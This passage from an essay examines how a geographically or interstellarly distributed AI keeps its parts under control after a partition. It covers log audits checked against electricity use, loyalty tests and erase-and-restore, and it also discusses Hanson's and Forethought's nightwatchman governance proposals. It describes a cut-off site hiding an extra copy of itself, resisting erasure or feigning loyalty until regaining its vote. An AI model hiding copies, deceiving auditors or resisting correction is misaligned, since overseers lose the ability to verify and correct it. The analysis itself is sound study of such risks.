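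Singapore's log of its actions needs outside checks as well. Virginia can compare the recorded payments with the recipients' accounts and the recorded shipments with satellite images. Electricity use may be especially informative. If the site used enough power for ten million hours of computing but its log accounts for only six million, it may have run something it isn't reporting, perhaps an extra copy of itself. Without such checks, it is unclear "whose version of events survives synchronization", as The Space Review puts it in discussing settlements separated by long delays.

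A complete check would take a lot of computation. Two eastern sites that are cut off for a day do two site-days of work. If checking takes as much computation as the work itself, the three western sites need 16 hours to check it all, and they can do nothing else in that time. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, takes much less computation to check than to produce. For the rest, the western sites could check a random sample and look closely at anything that affected weapons, money or the AI's own program.

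The AI would also need to test whether Singapore still has the same goal. Arbel and colleagues discuss a similar problem for AI-run companies. They expect the AI managers to grant broad permissions only to AIs that share their goals, to monitor and audit those AIs, and to test any new ones. A manager that chose badly could lose the company's assets. Virginia could likewise restore Singapore's powers gradually, starting with reporting observations and ending with voting on joint decisions. This would limit the early damage but wouldn't prove loyalty, because Singapore might behave well until it had its vote back and then rebel.

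A harsher method is to erase Singapore's copy of the AI, install the version from before the partition, and give it only the observations that the other sites have confirmed. Anything else Singapore learned would be lost. A loyal site might accept because the restored copy would pursue the same goal, while a site with a new goal would have reason to resist. Willingness to be erased is therefore some evidence of loyalty, though a disloyal site could agree after hiding another copy elsewhere.

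Singapore has to check Virginia too. An attacker might have cut the cable to take over the western sites, and having a majority wouldn't make them trustworthy. If each side refuses to restore the other's powers until it has finished its own checks, the AI may stay divided for some time after the cable is repaired.

### From one planet to many stars

The problem becomes much worse with distance. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) treats a partition as the extreme case of delay, much as Golab does. It shows that if the delay between sites grows without limit, either the data's inconsistency or the time users wait for an answer must also grow without limit. A distant colony with a perfect link is therefore in much the same position as a nearby site with a broken one. The colony can act on old news from Earth, or ask a question and wait for the reply.

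| Distant part of the AI | Time for a reply | Time to send help | Who must stop a threat there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, from Virginia | 0.16 seconds by straight fibre | Less than a day by air | Local machines, with help soon afterwards |
| Mars, from the Earth | 6 to 45 minutes | Months with today's rockets | Local machines for the first few months |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | More than 4 years | Local machines alone, in practice |
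| The Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | More than 2.5 million years | Local machines alone |

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, also matters. Curtis and colleagues estimate that, under fairly optimistic assumptions, a radio link in space would take about a day to send 10 terabytes, the contents of one large hard drive. If a colony learns more than that each day, and all of it matters to Earth, the backlog will grow even if the link never fails. For very large transfers, they suggest sending storage devices on spacecraft, which can carry far more data but arrive later. The parts of such an AI would have to agree on summaries and leave most of the details where they were.

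Curtis and colleagues expect a very large mind to have slow global processes that shape the goals of faster local ones, much like Sandberg's hierarchy. They report the view that a coherent mind may have no maximum size, so long as its organisation adapts to the delays, but add that building such a mind would require continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years. One method they propose is to let distant regions search for solutions separately, under different conditions and selective pressures, which preserves a useful variety of ideas. If the regions' goals can vary as well, this method would also tend to produce separate agents.

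A central government might limit its own expansion to stay in control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson argues that interstellar distances make it hard to require central approval for decisions in the colonies, and that colonists couldn't take part in government as equals without slowing it down dramatically. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo the government's success everywhere else. Hanson therefore thinks that a strong world government might be tempted to ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance. The government would then give up nearly everything it could have gained from other stars, and would be at a disadvantage if it ever met a civilisation that had expanded.

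Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes expanding and delegating instead. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a short universal code. The nightwatchman would stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony and stop the inhabitants from seizing others' resources, creating astronomical suffering or doing anything that could destroy the universe. It would also prevent any probe from leaving the colony without a copy of it. The colony could govern itself in all other matters.

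The nightwatchmen might amount to a singleton even though they could hardly ever consult one another. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a self-enforcing moral code that has spread everywhere, and the nightwatchmen fit this description fairly closely. The code they enforced would unite them, though they would have no unified experience and would make very few joint decisions.

The nightwatchmen could still disagree about the code. Forethought wants them to accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote. But a rule sent from Earth would take more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to reach much of the galaxy. Until it had reached every colony, different colonies would live under different versions of the code. Any part that had to be the same everywhere would have to be fixed before the probes left. Forethought acknowledges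 the danger of locking in a bad code, and would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

Forethought also sees a trade-off between diversity and security. Suppose any nightwatchman design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail and a 99% chance that none does. If a hundred colonies use independent designs, it is practically impossible for all of them to fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will. On Earth, independent designs are usually the better choice, because four sound sites can contain a fifth that has gone wrong. Between stars, help arrives too late, and if one rogue colony could destroy all the others, a single well-tested design might be safer.

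The claim that parts become separate agents is much stronger for an interstellar AI than for one on Earth, because an interstellar AI has more parts, each has longer to change, and each needs enough power to defend itself alone. Fixed goals would still help, but the AI would have to get them right before sending out probes, because it could never be sure of correcting every copy.

A split may stop mattering once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point. Each isolated region could then have its own singleton, by Bostrom's definition.
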